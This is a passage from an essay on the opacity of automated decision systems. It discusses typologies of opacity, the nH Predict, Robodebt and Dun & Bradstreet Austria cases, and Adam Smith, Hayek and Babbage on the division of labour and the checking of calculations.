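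Mann and colleagues group the first two sources as architectural, the next three as analytical and the last three as socio-technical. Their example of lost knowledge is COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s. Many businesses still use it, although its last generation of specialists is retiring. A benefit office that runs on COBOL might publish its entire program and still have no employee who could explain why it refused a claim.

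The paper acknowledges that the groups overlap. Complexity is a problem only for readers with limited minds, so it could count as analytical, and lost knowledge is a form of missing knowledge. The paper also states that one system can have several sources of opacity at once. It sketches a practical procedure in which an investigator asks first whether anyone is concealing the system, and then whether it is opaque to the relevant experts. If it is not opaque to them, the problem probably lies in what laypeople lack. The order is sensible, since an outsider can hardly judge how complex a system is before seeing it. But an investigator who stopped after finding concealment might win a disclosure order and receive something unreadable. The paper describes its work as a starting point that practitioners still have to validate.

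### Secrecy that serves the decision-maker

Cofone recognises three kinds of opacity that closely resemble Burrell's: technical complexity, the literacy gap and deliberate secrecy. He considers deliberate secrecy the most consequential, because it is a policy decision that people often present as a technical fact. His essay applies an argument he developed with the law professor Katherine Strandburg, in which they treat algorithmic opacity as a principal-agent problem.

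Economists use this term when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and knows more than the principal about what it is doing. (An agent in Humphreys's sense is someone who knows or fails to know something.) For example, a householder who hires a roofer cannot see whether the roofer replaced the rotten beam. With automated decisions, the public is the principal, and the body that designs or uses the system is the agent. The agent may serve its own interests when it builds the system and when it decides how much to reveal.

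The first opportunity arises because most systems measure a stand-in for what their users care about. Cofone's example is a program that predicts healthcare costs when the institution should care about healthcare needs. The stand-in is convenient for the institution, but most of the harm falls on the people who are misjudged. Secrecy makes a poor choice of stand-in hard to detect.

Cofone's main case is nH Predict, a program that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company described it as a "care-support tool". The news outlet STAT reported that managers set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the program's predictions. A US Senate investigation found that the company's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after the program was introduced. UnitedHealth resisted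 disclosure for years, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to produce policies, training materials and other internal documents.

Cofone emphasizes two further figures, one of which he attributes to the lawsuit. Patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. He concludes that the system was producing errors at scale with almost no correction. The figures do not quite establish this. Out of 100,000 refusals, fewer than 200 would be appealed, leaving more than 99,800 that nobody reviewed. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be much lower than nine in ten. Still, the figures give a regulator good reason to examine a random sample of the remaining refusals. The company could have reported these figures years earlier without revealing anything about the program's code.

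Institutions that withhold such information usually argue that people would game the system. Cofone replies that disclosure enables gaming only if people can easily change what the system measures, and if the change does not make them more deserving of the favourable decision. A borrower who pays her bills on time for five years to improve her credit score has not gamed the system, because she has become a better risk.

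The benefit office's savings limit shows that the conditions can hold. An applicant with 6,200 euros could lend her sister 200 euros for a week, which would cost her nothing and leave her need for help unchanged. The office therefore has a real reason for secrecy, but that reason does not justify keeping everything secret. The office could still publish how many claims it refuses, how many refusals a tribunal overturns, and whether the figures differ between groups of applicants, since none of this would help anyone hide savings.

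Error figures of this kind can also show what an institution is trying to avoid. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims and gets 40 wrong, paying 2 people who did not qualify and refusing 38 who did. Officials have an incentive to produce this pattern, because newspapers report wrongful payments and wrongly refused claimants often give up. The pattern gives the office something specific to explain, but it does not prove bad faith, since a legislature may have decided that wrongful payments are worse. Establishing which decisions were wrong also requires an independent review.

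A public office can easily be regarded as the public's agent. A private insurer or employer works for its owners, and treating it as the public's agent too depends on laws against discrimination and unfair dealing, which give it duties to people outside the firm. Economists would ordinarily call the harm a firm's errors do to others an externality, as they do with pollution. The principal-agent description adds that only the firm can see how much care it took, which is why disclosure matters so much in this account.

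Self-interest is best understood as a motive that can lie behind any of the sources of opacity in the table. A firm may choose a model nobody can read where a simple one would work nearly as well, or it may save money by leaving the program undocumented. In these cases the complexity or lost knowledge results from the firm's choice. But Cofone goes too far in concluding that algorithmic opacity is a governance problem and not a fact about technology. He concedes in the same essay that engineers often cannot say exactly why a particular input produced a particular output, and a court order would not enable them to.

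### Robodebt

The Australian government used its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, to try to recover money it believed it had overpaid to people on benefits. The scheme's central calculation was simple enough to do by hand. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explained what went wrong in its July 2023 report. The law set benefit payments by a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only how much an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. When a person did not supply fortnightly figures, the system spread the total evenly over the period.

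Suppose a woman earned 13,000 dollars in a year, all of it in 10 fortnights of work at 1,300 dollars each. She had no income in the other 16 fortnights, and claimed benefits only for those. Averaging gives

13,000 ÷ 26 = 500 dollars a fortnight,

so the system now shows income in 16 fortnights that had none. Under a simplified benefit rule, the government pays 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100. She correctly reported no income and received 16 × 500 = 8,000 dollars. With an income of 500 dollars, she would have been entitled to only 500 − 0.5 × 400 = 300 dollars a fortnight, or 4,800 in all. The system concludes that she owes 3,200 dollars, when in fact she owes nothing.

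The calculation was simple enough for anyone who can divide to check, but the people who received the demands could not see it. The letters asked them to confirm or correct their income and did not make clear that the department would spread it evenly if they gave no further details. A woman who had earned 13,000 dollars might well confirm the figure, because it was true. The demands also went back several years, and many people no longer had the payslips that would have shown when they worked.

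Robodebt combined secrecy with a separate obstacle, missing payslips. Disclosure would have helped, because a one-page letter showing the division would have told anyone with irregular work what was wrong. But without payslips, even someone who fully understood the averaging might have been unable to prove her true fortnightly income. This obstacle resembles what Mann and colleagues call lost knowledge, except that the missing information was about the person and not the program.

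Expertise was also divided. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Royal Commission found that the proposal on which Cabinet approved the scheme in 2015 did not disclose the legal problem. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income alone had no proper legal basis. The ministers who approved the scheme could have followed the arithmetic as easily as anyone else, but they needed to know that the department's own lawyers had rejected the assumption behind it.

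Schliesser's test applies to the responsible agent, so the result here depends on whether that agent is the department or Cabinet. The department could survey the whole calculation in time, but Cabinet lacked a relevant fact. As with the secret savings limit, the test doesn't cover the person the decision affects.

Robodebt also shows that a survey can miss an error. A clerk who checked each operation against the program would have found no mistake, since 13,000 divided by 26 is 500. The clerk would have found the error only by comparing the first step with the benefits law, which requires income to be counted in the fortnight to which it belongs. Whether a survey would have exposed the error therefore depends on whether a step is "right" when it follows the program or when it follows the law.

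The principal-agent account fits the case well. The government used an averaged figure in place of actual fortnightly income because it expected to save money, and the people misjudged as a result had to prove the mistake. The account explains why the scheme was attractive and why officials did not correct it sooner, but not how someone who has lost her payslips could recover them.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

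In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the decision was opaque partly because a company refused to disclose its method and partly because the customer might not have understood it. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated credit assessment. She asked how the company had reached this judgment, and it relied on trade secrecy to resist giving her the details.

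The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court asked the EU Court of Justice what this means, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise, accessible and intelligible.

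The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet the standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a company might instead tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In philosophical terms, the customer has a right to understand the decision, and access to every step does not satisfy that right. The Court's suggestion resembles the test of understanding that Beisbart takes from Hills, which is whether a person can reason about how an outcome would vary.

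The Court held that a company cannot withhold an explanation merely by claiming trade secrecy, and that an Austrian rule that generally excluded access in such cases was incompatible with the regulation. However, the customer does not automatically receive everything. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or to a court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much she may see.

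*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) explains why a complete formula could still be the wrong answer. Besold and Uckelman distinguish reasons from explanations. If a bank tells an applicant that the algorithm returned a "no", it has given her a reason for the refusal, but in most cases it has explained nothing. They compare this to telling a child "because I said so". On their account, a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question and enables the person to act in a more informed way. They also hold that an explanation only needs to be approximately true.

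The first two conditions fit the judgment closely. The third is harder to reconcile with it, because the Court required an account of what the company actually did. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to appeal. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant over an old address, but the lender tells her that her income was too low, because that is roughly how the model behaves for most people. She might spend a year looking for a better-paid job and be refused again. Besold and Uckelman's tolerance for approximation is reasonable when an explanation only leaves out detail, but an explanation that names the wrong factor would fail their own requirement that it help her to act.

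The kind of explanation the Court suggests reveals more about some processes than others. For the benefit office's secret rule, the explanation would be that the claimant would have qualified with 200 euros less in savings. This tells her the whole rule, including the limit that the office wanted to hide. For the small neural network, the office might say that the score would have risen from 0.41 to 0.5 if her monthly income had been 90 euros lower. This is useful to her, but the 5,000 weights remain almost as secret as before. The conflict between explanation and secrecy is therefore greatest for the simplest rules, and a company with a complicated model has less to lose from giving such an explanation.

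However, a company has more freedom to mislead, because many different changes could raise the score to 0.5 and it could choose the one that made it look best. For example, it could mention income and omit the claimant's postcode. A regulator or court that sees the whole model can check for this, which is a good reason to send it the disputed material even when the customer receives only a few sentences.

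### Species, genus or cause

Lists of the kinds of opacity often include "epistemic" opacity, but it is unclear what belongs under that heading. In the main text of his post on language models, Schliesser uses "Humphreys opacity" and "epistemic opacity" interchangeably, but his footnote treats Humphreys opacity as one kind of epistemic opacity. The footnote is more accurate, because people can fail to know or understand a process in many ways besides being unable to survey its steps in the time available.

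Epistemic opacity can be classed as one kind of opacity, alongside secrecy and lack of training. On this view, a trade secret is a social barrier that disclosure removes, and epistemic opacity is the opacity that remains when everything is disclosed and the reader is competent. Schliesser's remark about Burrell suggests this classification, since he associates Humphreys's notion with only one of her three kinds. The classification is useful in practice because reformers can see from it that publishing the code will not always help.

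But this arrangement conflicts with Humphreys's basic definition. The woman charged 3,200 dollars did not know about the averaging, so secrecy made the process epistemically opaque to her. The arrangement fits *essential* epistemic opacity better, but secrecy and essential opacity can still occur together, because a vendor can keep secret a model that no human could have surveyed anyway.

Another option is to treat all opacity as epistemic and to credit Humphreys with discovering one of its causes. Beisbart's account suggests this, because it ties opacity to knowledge and understanding and counts the large number of steps in a simulation among its causes. Mann and colleagues cite Beisbart when they define a system as opaque if there is some barrier to knowing or understanding it. They have to widen his account, though, because its standard of the average scientist leaves out secrets that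 insiders know.

This arrangement rightly makes knowledge and understanding the common factor, since a locked filing cabinet matters to a claimant only because it keeps her from knowing or understanding something. The arrangement is less accurate about Humphreys, whose basic definition names no cause of opacity. He mentions great length and speed in his examples and in his reasons for thinking that computational science is new.

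All opacity is epistemic if "epistemic" just means "to do with knowledge and understanding". But not all opacity is epistemic in Humphreys's sense if the relevant elements are the steps of the process, because the small network remains opaque to the clerk who has checked every step.

Another view is that one process can have several kinds of opacity at once. Both cases support this. Robodebt combined an undisclosed method with missing payslips and legal advice that did not reach Cabinet. Dun & Bradstreet withheld its method as a trade secret, and the Court recognised that the customer would have learned little from a complex formula. Someone who classified each process under a single kind of opacity would have recommended only disclosure in both cases.

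The same program can also be opaque in different ways to people in different roles, so asking what kind of opacity it has requires specifying a role. *Solving the Black Box Problem* takes a list of roles around a machine-learning system from a paper by Tomsett and colleagues and illustrates them with a bank's program for assessing loans. Operators enter the data, executors act on the output, creators build the system, examiners audit it, and the decision-subject is the loan applicant. Secrecy may affect only the applicant. An examiner may have every file but too little time to study them all, and a creator may know all the weights without knowing what they represent.

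The second and third arrangements are compatible, because one concerns what the kinds have in common and the other how they combine. Together they fit the cases best. Opacity is the general category, and its kinds are different barriers to knowledge or understanding. Epistemic opacity in Humphreys's basic sense is a condition that most of these barriers can produce. Neither this condition nor its essential form is simply an alternative to secrecy.

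Although the kinds of opacity overlap, distinguishing them helps show which barriers a particular person would still face if one were removed. If the Australian government had disclosed the averaging, most people with irregular work could have seen the error at once, and those without payslips would at least have known what they needed to prove. If Dun & Bradstreet had published its formula, most customers would have needed someone to interpret it. With a complete record of the rent simulation's run, the claimant and her adviser would have nothing more to request from the office, but they would still not have enough time to check it.

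## Adam Smith on the workshop and the market

Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with the division of labour, which he thought had increased productivity more than anything else. The first chapter starts with a pin workshop and ends with a day-labourer's coat, kitchen grate and window glass. Schliesser sees two kinds of process here, one that a person can survey and one that nobody can. Smith was explaining why some countries are rich, so it is unclear how much he meant to say about what people can know.

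### From wire to paper

In Smith's workshop, one man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, a fourth sharpens the point, and a fifth grinds the other end to take the head. Making the head takes two or three operations. Fixing it on, whitening the pins and sticking them into paper are each separate jobs. Smith put the total at "about eighteen", although he listed only ten or eleven. Econlib's *Of the Division of Labor* reprints the chapter with notes by Edwin Cannan, an economist who edited Smith's book. Cannan believed Smith took the number from the French *Encyclopédie*, whose article on pins appeared in 1755, and noted that an English cyclopaedia had counted twenty-five. Even for a pin, the number of steps depends on the workshop and who is counting.

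Smith had seen a small workshop where ten men shared the operations, some of them doing two or three each. On a good day they made about 48,000 pins, or 4,800 for each man. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could not make twenty in a day, and perhaps not even one. The man who sharpens the points needs only practice and a straight piece of wire, so he can do his job without knowing how to whiten a pin.

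Smith's chapter doesn't mention an overseer, but one could follow a pin through the workshop. The operations come in a fixed order, and each visibly changes the metal. The overseer can pick up a piece at any bench and compare it with what that bench should produce. If the finished pins have loose heads, he goes to the man who fixes the heads on. He can inspect the whole process in one walk around the room, provided he knows what a good pin looks like at each stage.

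In this way the overseer surveys the method, not all of the day's work. If every pin went through eighteen separate operations, 48,000 pins would require 864,000 operations, or twenty a second over a twelve-hour day. He relies on each man repeating the same operation, which lets him infer a good deal about a bench's pins from a few of them. The benefit office's adviser is in a similar position when he has read the rent program but not followed a run of it. The overseer's survey also leaves out the mining and smelting of the metal, which other people did elsewhere.

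### A coat and a pair of shears

Near the end of the chapter, Smith discusses the coarse woollen coat of a day-labourer. He names nine trades that work on the wool, among many others, from the shepherd to the dresser who finishes the cloth. Merchants and carriers move the materials, and sailors, shipbuilders and rope-makers help to bring the dyes from distant countries. All these people also need tools, and for the shears that clip the wool Smith lists ten more trades, including the miner, the charcoal burner, the brick-maker and the smith. He writes that the number of people who contribute to the labourer's belongings "exceeds all computation".

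The number of trades involved grows quickly when we count those that made the tools. Suppose each of the nine trades uses one tool, every tool takes ten trades to make, and no trade appears twice. Ninety trades then make the first set of tools, 900 make the tools for those ninety, and 9,000 make the tools for the 900. In reality trades recur, since the smith who forges the shears uses a hammer that a smith made. This keeps the total down, but it also means the process has no natural first step, so anyone counting the contributors has to decide where to stop.

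A few lines later Smith speaks of "many thousands" of people, a large but countable number, so he can hardly have meant that no figure exists. He may have meant that nobody could work it out, or he may have been speaking for emphasis. Cannan thought Smith probably took the whole paragraph from his lecture notes, and that it drew on Thomas Mun, John Locke and Bernard Mandeville. Listing the trades behind an ordinary object was therefore not new. Smith used the list to show how well cooperation supplies even a poor man in a rich country, and he ended by comparing the labourer's comforts with those of princes and kings.

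### What the spectator can see

Schliesser calls the work in Smith's pin workshop a concentrated division of labour because it happens under one roof. Smith's example of the coat involves a distributed division of labour, in which many people work without following a common plan. In *On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining*, Schliesser attributes to Smith the view that at least parts of a concentrated process are fully surveyable and that a distributed process is not.

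In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser concedes that Smith need not be claiming in the passage about the coat that the market is always opaque in principle, although Schliesser thinks Smith held that view elsewhere. Smith may mean only that in rich countries the work is spread so widely that people cannot follow how labour and materials become finished goods.

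The second paragraph of Smith's chapter supports Schliesser more directly than the remark about computation does. In it, Smith explains why people notice the division of labour most in minor trades. A trade that meets a small demand needs few workmen, who can often work in one building, "placed at once under the view of the spectator". A great manufacture employs so many people in each branch that no building could hold them all, and a visitor can seldom see more than one branch at a time.

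But this contrast is between small and large manufactures, not between a workshop and a market. A single owner could run every branch of a large manufacture according to one plan. Smith's spectator also only looks. A patient visitor could go round the linen trade branch by branch, and Smith does not discuss whether that visitor could tell good work from bad. Heath, in *What's Not to See?*, criticises the philosopher Michel Foucault for saying that Smith emphasised the invisibility of the economy. Schliesser's reading is more modest than Foucault's, but it too goes further than the text. Smith observed that the division of labour is hard to see when it is very large. Schliesser adds the idea that nobody can check it, which is a natural extension. Schliesser treats Prony's tables as an exception to the contrast, but Prony took the idea for them from this same chapter.

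### An echo in Paley

Schliesser noticed Smith's phrase "exceeds all computation" in William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802). Paley, an English clergyman, argued that living things must have had a designer, just as a watch must have had a maker. He wrote that nature shows every sign of design that a watch does, but to a degree that "exceeds all computation". Schliesser offers the shared phrase as "some evidence" that Paley had read Smith.

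The evidence is weak. The match is only three words long, and Smith was counting people, whereas Paley was comparing nature's mechanisms with human ones. Writers on natural theology also had their own reasons to talk about computation. John Wesley's compendium of natural philosophy, reproduced by Wesley Center Online, contains a "computation" that the world has ten thousand insect species. Wesley then praises the wisdom of their creator by comparing him to an artificer who can make both clocks and watches. Paley knew other books of this kind. *Paley the Plagiarist?*, from the American National Center for Science Education, recounts an accusation that *Natural Theology* was a "mere running commentary" on a book by the Dutch writer Bernard Nieuwentyt.

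Paley may well have read Smith, but the phrase they share is weak evidence of this, and both men could have picked it up elsewhere. A better reason to think so is that Paley wrote on economics himself, in a chapter of a book published in 1785, nine years after *The Wealth of Nations*. *Paley, William (1743–1805)* (Waterman, 2018) likens part of that chapter to Mandeville, whom Cannan suggested as one of the sources for Smith's paragraph.

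Paley's argument bears on opacity even if he never read Smith's book. "Does one man in a million know how oval frames are turned?" he asked. He thought a person could be certain that somebody made a thing without knowing how it was made. Schliesser points out that Paley and the atheist he was arguing against agree that most of nature's mechanisms are hidden. They disagree about what people may still conclude.

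### Too many people, or knowledge in too many places

A market may be hard to survey because too many people contribute to it, or because nobody ever brings together what they know. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith and the Knowledge Problem* (2021) connects the two ideas with the remark that "the division of labor means a division of knowledge". They are still separate obstacles, because hiring more clerks helps with the number of people but not with their scattered knowledge.

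The number of contributors alone need not prevent a survey. Suppose 9,000 people contributed to the labourer's coat, and each wrote a page explaining what he did and why. A clerk who spent ten minutes on each page would finish in 1,500 hours, or about nine months of ordinary work, and ten clerks would finish in a month. Surveying all the goods in a country would take a vast number of clerks, but the difficulty would still be time and expense. The coat is surveyable in principle, given enough readers and a complete set of pages.

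The economist Friedrich Hayek gave reasons to doubt that anyone could gather all the knowledge an economy uses. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning, in which one authority directs the whole economy. He wrote that the knowledge a planner would need exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" among separate people. One person knows that a machine is standing idle. A shipper makes his living from cargo space that would otherwise go empty, and an estate agent from opportunities that last only a short time. Hayek argued that such knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to a particular decision.

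Dispersed knowledge can be an obstacle even when few people are involved. Suppose a farmer sells his hay early because one corner of the barn smells damp. A carter moves it cheaply because he would otherwise drive home empty, and a stable-keeper buys it because he expects two more horses on Friday. None of the three knows all the reasons, and a list of their names would not explain the price of the hay.

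Hayek's main example is tin. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. People who use substitutes for tin adjust in turn, and so do people who use substitutes for those. Hayek says that all these people work as one market, although none of them sees the whole of it, because their limited views overlap. He says that months of investigation could not establish who they all are.

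Prices therefore let people respond sensibly to a process they cannot see, but do not make that process surveyable. A manufacturer who pays 12 shillings for tin that used to cost 10 knows that tin has become harder to get. He cannot tell from the price whether the cause was a flooded mine or a merchant's mistake, because a single number reflects all the causes together.

Hayek thought it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could have reached the market's solution. But he argued, in criticizing the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that anyone who imagines such a mind has assumed the real problem away. Humphreys objected to imaginary instant computers on much the same ground. An imaginary mind that knows everything and never tires would not be hindered by the number of contributors or the dispersal of their knowledge.

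More human readers can deal with a large number of contributors, at least up to a point. But they cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down and that the carter himself forgot by the following week. The same is true of random numbers that a simulation did not record. The reason is lost because no record of it survives, not because the knowledge was dispersed among many people. If an investigator reached the farmer, the carter and the stable-keeper the same evening, she could put the whole story together.

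Her inquiry would also come too late for the planner Hayek had in mind, who needs the facts before deciding, while they are still changing. An auditor can collect them afterwards, but even with a full record of the steps in a market, she might not be able to tell which were right. The overseer of the pin workshop can call a blunt pin a mistake because the workshop's plan determines what each bench should produce. In a market, people pursue aims whose relative importance, Hayek says, only they know. If the farmer sold his hay for less than he could have got, the auditor cannot call it an error without knowing how badly he needed the money that day.

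### The boy at the fire-engine

Smith thought the division of labour also leads to new machines, because people who give their whole attention to one simple operation are more likely to find an easier way of doing it. He believed that common workmen had invented many of the machines in the most subdivided trades. In his example, a boy working an early steam engine, or fire-engine, had to open and close the passage between the boiler and the cylinder as the piston rose and fell. One boy, who wanted to play with his friends, tied a string from the valve handle to another part of the machine, so that the engine's own motion worked the valve.

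To automate his task, the boy had to notice that a certain part of the engine always moved when he had to move the handle. He did not need to know why steam drives a piston or what the engine was for.

Cannan's notes on Econlib describe the story as largely mythical and trace it to a misreading of a 1744 book by J. T. Desaguliers. In Desaguliers's account, a boy called Humphry Potter added a catch that let the engine's beam do the work, which raised the engine's speed from at most ten strokes a minute to fifteen or sixteen but left it with a tangle of catches and strings. In 1718 Henry Beighton built an engine without them, in which the beam itself did everything better. This version fits Smith's general point about invention from inside a task, but it also suggests that such invention has a limit. Potter could speed up the engine while doing his own job, but simplifying it probably required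 someone who could consider how all the parts worked together.

Smith thought some inventors were in a different position from the boy. He credited some improvements to specialist machine-makers, and others to philosophers, whose trade is "not to do any thing, but to observe every thing". This lets them combine things that nobody working on a single task would have connected.

Pasquinelli, who has written a history of artificial intelligence, reads Smith as saying that people invent new machines by imitating how a workplace organises its tasks. In *A Nitpicky post on Matteo Pasquinelli's The Eye of the Master*, Schliesser argues that Smith instead attributes these inventions to the worker's concentrated attention. The passage supports Schliesser, since the boy's string does not copy the layout of anything. In an essay for Liberty Fund (2026), Schliesser also finds an account of bottom-up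 innovation in the chapter.

This disagreement affects who understands the machine. Someone who built a machine by copying the organisation of a workshop would have to know that organisation first, but someone can improve a single task without knowing it. A workshop may therefore come to depend on a device that its overseer never planned. He can still survey the process if he sees the string and asks what it does. If the boy has left and the string is hidden inside a casing, he may not find out about it until it breaks.

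Smith was also less confident elsewhere that narrow work encourages thought. As AdamSmithWorks notes, he added an essential qualification some 770 pages later, warning that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations has little occasion to use his understanding. Years of the same task may therefore leave a worker unable to think of the inventions that attention to it can prompt.

### Those whose trade is to observe everything

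Philosophy, which for Smith included much of what people now call science, also becomes a specialised trade as society develops. Smith wrote that it splits into branches, each with its own "tribe or class of philosophers". Each philosopher becomes more expert in his own branch, and the total quantity of science grows. Smith presented this as an advantage and mentioned no drawbacks.

Schliesser infers that if a philosopher's trade is to observe everything, the growth of specialised science makes that trade steadily harder. Suppose a science has five branches that each produce 40 books a year, and a diligent reader can get through all 200. If specialisation leads to twenty branches with 100 books each, the same reader can manage only a tenth of them. Many of the books will also be too technical for an outsider to follow, even with more time. Schliesser mentions both obstacles and suspects that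 they also make it harder to govern well, a worry he associates with Rousseau.

Schliesser finds a hint of this in Smith's wording. The chapter's first sentence credits the division of labour with most of the "skill, dexterity, and judgment" that people bring to their work. When Smith comes to philosophy, he says that specialisation improves dexterity and saves time, but he doesn't mention judgment. Schliesser suspects that the omission is deliberate. A simpler explanation is that Smith was repeating himself. Earlier in the chapter, he said that divided labour produces more because workers become more dexterous, lose less time between tasks, and invent machines. His sentence about philosophy repeats the first two reasons, so he may not have been thinking about judgment at all. Schliesser's inference is plausible even without the hint, because it needs only Smith's description of the philosopher's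 trade and the growth in the quantity of science.

How serious the problem is depends on what observing everything involves. A philosopher who tries to check the work in every branch will fail, but he can still combine results taken from specialists without going through the steps behind them, much as the manufacturer takes the price of tin from the market. He then has to trust people whose work he cannot assess, and if two branches give conflicting results, he may be unable to tell which is wrong.

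Philosophers are still better placed than buyers of tin, because scholars publish their arguments, and a reader with enough time and training can work through them. The main obstacles to surveying a science are therefore the amount of material and the difficulty of learning to read it. Hayek's obstacle also applies where knowledge is never written down, as when an experimenter can tell from the sound of a pump that a measurement will be bad.

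## Babbage on calculation that a mathematician can check

Charles Babbage thought that dividing mental work could be as profitable as dividing the work of making pins, and Prony's mathematical tables were his main evidence. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, he accepted Adam Smith's three reasons why divided labour produces more, and added a fourth that he considered the most important. An employer who splits a job into processes can buy exactly the amount of skill that each process needs. Babbage calculated that pins would cost nearly four times as much if one man, skilled enough for the best-paid operation, did all the work.

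An employer who divides a calculation according to this principle saves money by paying for mathematical knowledge only where the work requires it, so most of the people doing the arithmetic will not know what it is for. Whether anyone can check the result then depends on what the few trained people can see.

### Prony's three sections

The French government ordered the tables in 1793 to go with its new decimal measures, which divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90. They were to contain sines, the logarithms of sines and tangents, and the logarithms of all numbers up to 200,000. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so an astronomer could multiply two long numbers by looking up their logarithms, adding them, and finding the number whose logarithm was the sum.

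Prony concluded that even with three or four able helpers he would not live long enough to finish. By his own account, he then came across *The Wealth of Nations* at a bookseller's, opened it at the chapter on pins, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, points out that the story can't be entirely right, because Prony said his classes at the École Polytechnique had prepared him for the idea, and the school did not yet exist.

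Babbage describes three sections:

- Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas that many people could most easily work with at the same time. They did almost none of the arithmetic.
- Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into numbers, gave out the starting values, and checked what came back.
- Sixty to eighty people, known as computers, only added and subtracted. Nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, and Babbage reports that these usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

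The last group was probably much smaller than Prony claimed. He gave the figure of sixty to eighty in 1801, and by 1832 he was writing of 150 to 200. Roegel went through the salary lists and concluded that there were never more than 20 or 25 computers. The workload is also consistent with a small group. Roegel estimates that the office had to produce about 400,000 values twice over and that a computer produced about 100 correct values a day, so the work required 8,000 days of labor. Sixteen people could do this in 500 days. Seventy would have needed only about 114 days, but the project lasted from 1793 to 1796.

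The lists also give some of the computers' first names, and these are men's names, so Schliesser's remark in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* that computers at the time were usually women does not seem to fit this office. The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness popularised the story that the computers were hairdressers who had lost their work when the Revolution changed the fashion in hair. The story goes back to a friend of Prony's. Roegel accepts that it was true of some of the computers, but suggests that there may have been only two or three. Another computer, Louis Saget, worked alongside his father. In 1795 he wrote to Prony that he calculated 200 logarithms a day but earned 2,600 francs when others earned 3,400, and Prony raised his pay to 3,000.

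### Finding a mistake without repeating the work

The method of differences let Prony's computers work using only addition and subtraction. The formula x² + x + 41, which Babbage used to demonstrate his first machine, illustrates the method. Each first difference below is a value minus the one above it, and each second difference is a first difference minus the one above it.

| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
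|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

Going from x to x + 1 raises the value by 2x + 2, and this increase grows by 2 each time, so the second difference is always 2. Someone who has never heard of x² can therefore continue the table by adding 2 to 8 to get 10, then 10 to 61 to get 71, and so on.

A checker can also use the differences to find a mistake without working out the formula for any row. Suppose a copyist writes 48 instead of 47. The first differences become 2, 5, 5, 8 and the second differences become 3, 0, 3. The correct second differences are 2, 2, 2, so these are too high by 1, too low by 2, and too high by 1. The middle of this pattern marks the wrong value. If the copyist had written 57, an error of 10, the second differences would have been 12, −18, 12.

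A computer makes a different kind of mistake when he gets a sum wrong and carries on from the result. If he adds 4 to 43, gets 48, and continues correctly, his next values are 54 and 62 instead of 53 and 61. If he gets the first difference wrong, writing 5 instead of 4, he continues with 48, 55 and 64, and the error grows with every row. Either way the last value is wrong, so a checker who knows the correct value can tell that there is a mistake above it.

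Prony's second section used this property for the logarithms. For numbers above 10,000, its members directly calculated one logarithm in every 200, along with six orders of differences. They could find the logarithm of 10,200, for example, from those of small numbers, because 10,200 = 100 × 102 and 102 = 2 × 3 × 17. The differences of a logarithm never become exactly constant, but the highest ones change so little over 200 rows that a computer could treat them as constant. He filled in the logarithms from 10,001 onwards by adding and subtracting, and his result for 10,200 was supposed to match the one calculated directly. The 950 direct calculations helped to check 190,000 logarithms.

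The match is not exact, because each row involves rounding. The last four of the fourteen decimals in the logarithm of 10,200 should be 6192, but Roegel got 6204 when he reconstructed the calculation using the most common rounding method. The second section therefore had to know how large a gap rounding could cause before it could conclude that a computer had made a mistake.

### From computers to wheels

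Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the work of the third section. To explain it to readers untrained in mathematics, he asked them to imagine three clocks, A, B and C, each with one hand and a thousand divisions on its face. Pulling a clock's string makes it strike the number its hand points to. Each stroke of B moves A's hand forward one division, and each stroke of C moves B's hand the same way.

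Babbage's own example is the table of squares, but the clocks also work for x² + x + 41. Clock A holds the value, clock B the first difference and clock C the constant second difference. A starts at 41, and B and C both start at 2. The operator pulls the strings of A, B and C in that order, then repeats. In the first round, A strikes 41, B strikes 2, which moves A to 43, and C strikes 2, which moves B to 4. In the second, A strikes 43, B moves A to 47, and C moves B to 6. A then strikes 47, 53 and 61 in the next three rounds. The clocks do the same work that one of Prony's computers did with a pen.

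In an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, Babbage reported that a small working model had produced thirty values of this formula in two and a half minutes. The full engine would have had more columns, for higher differences, and more wheels in each column, for longer numbers. Roegel explains that it would only have added, so to subtract 17 on ten wheels, it would have added 9,999,999,983 and dropped the 1 that carried past the last wheel.

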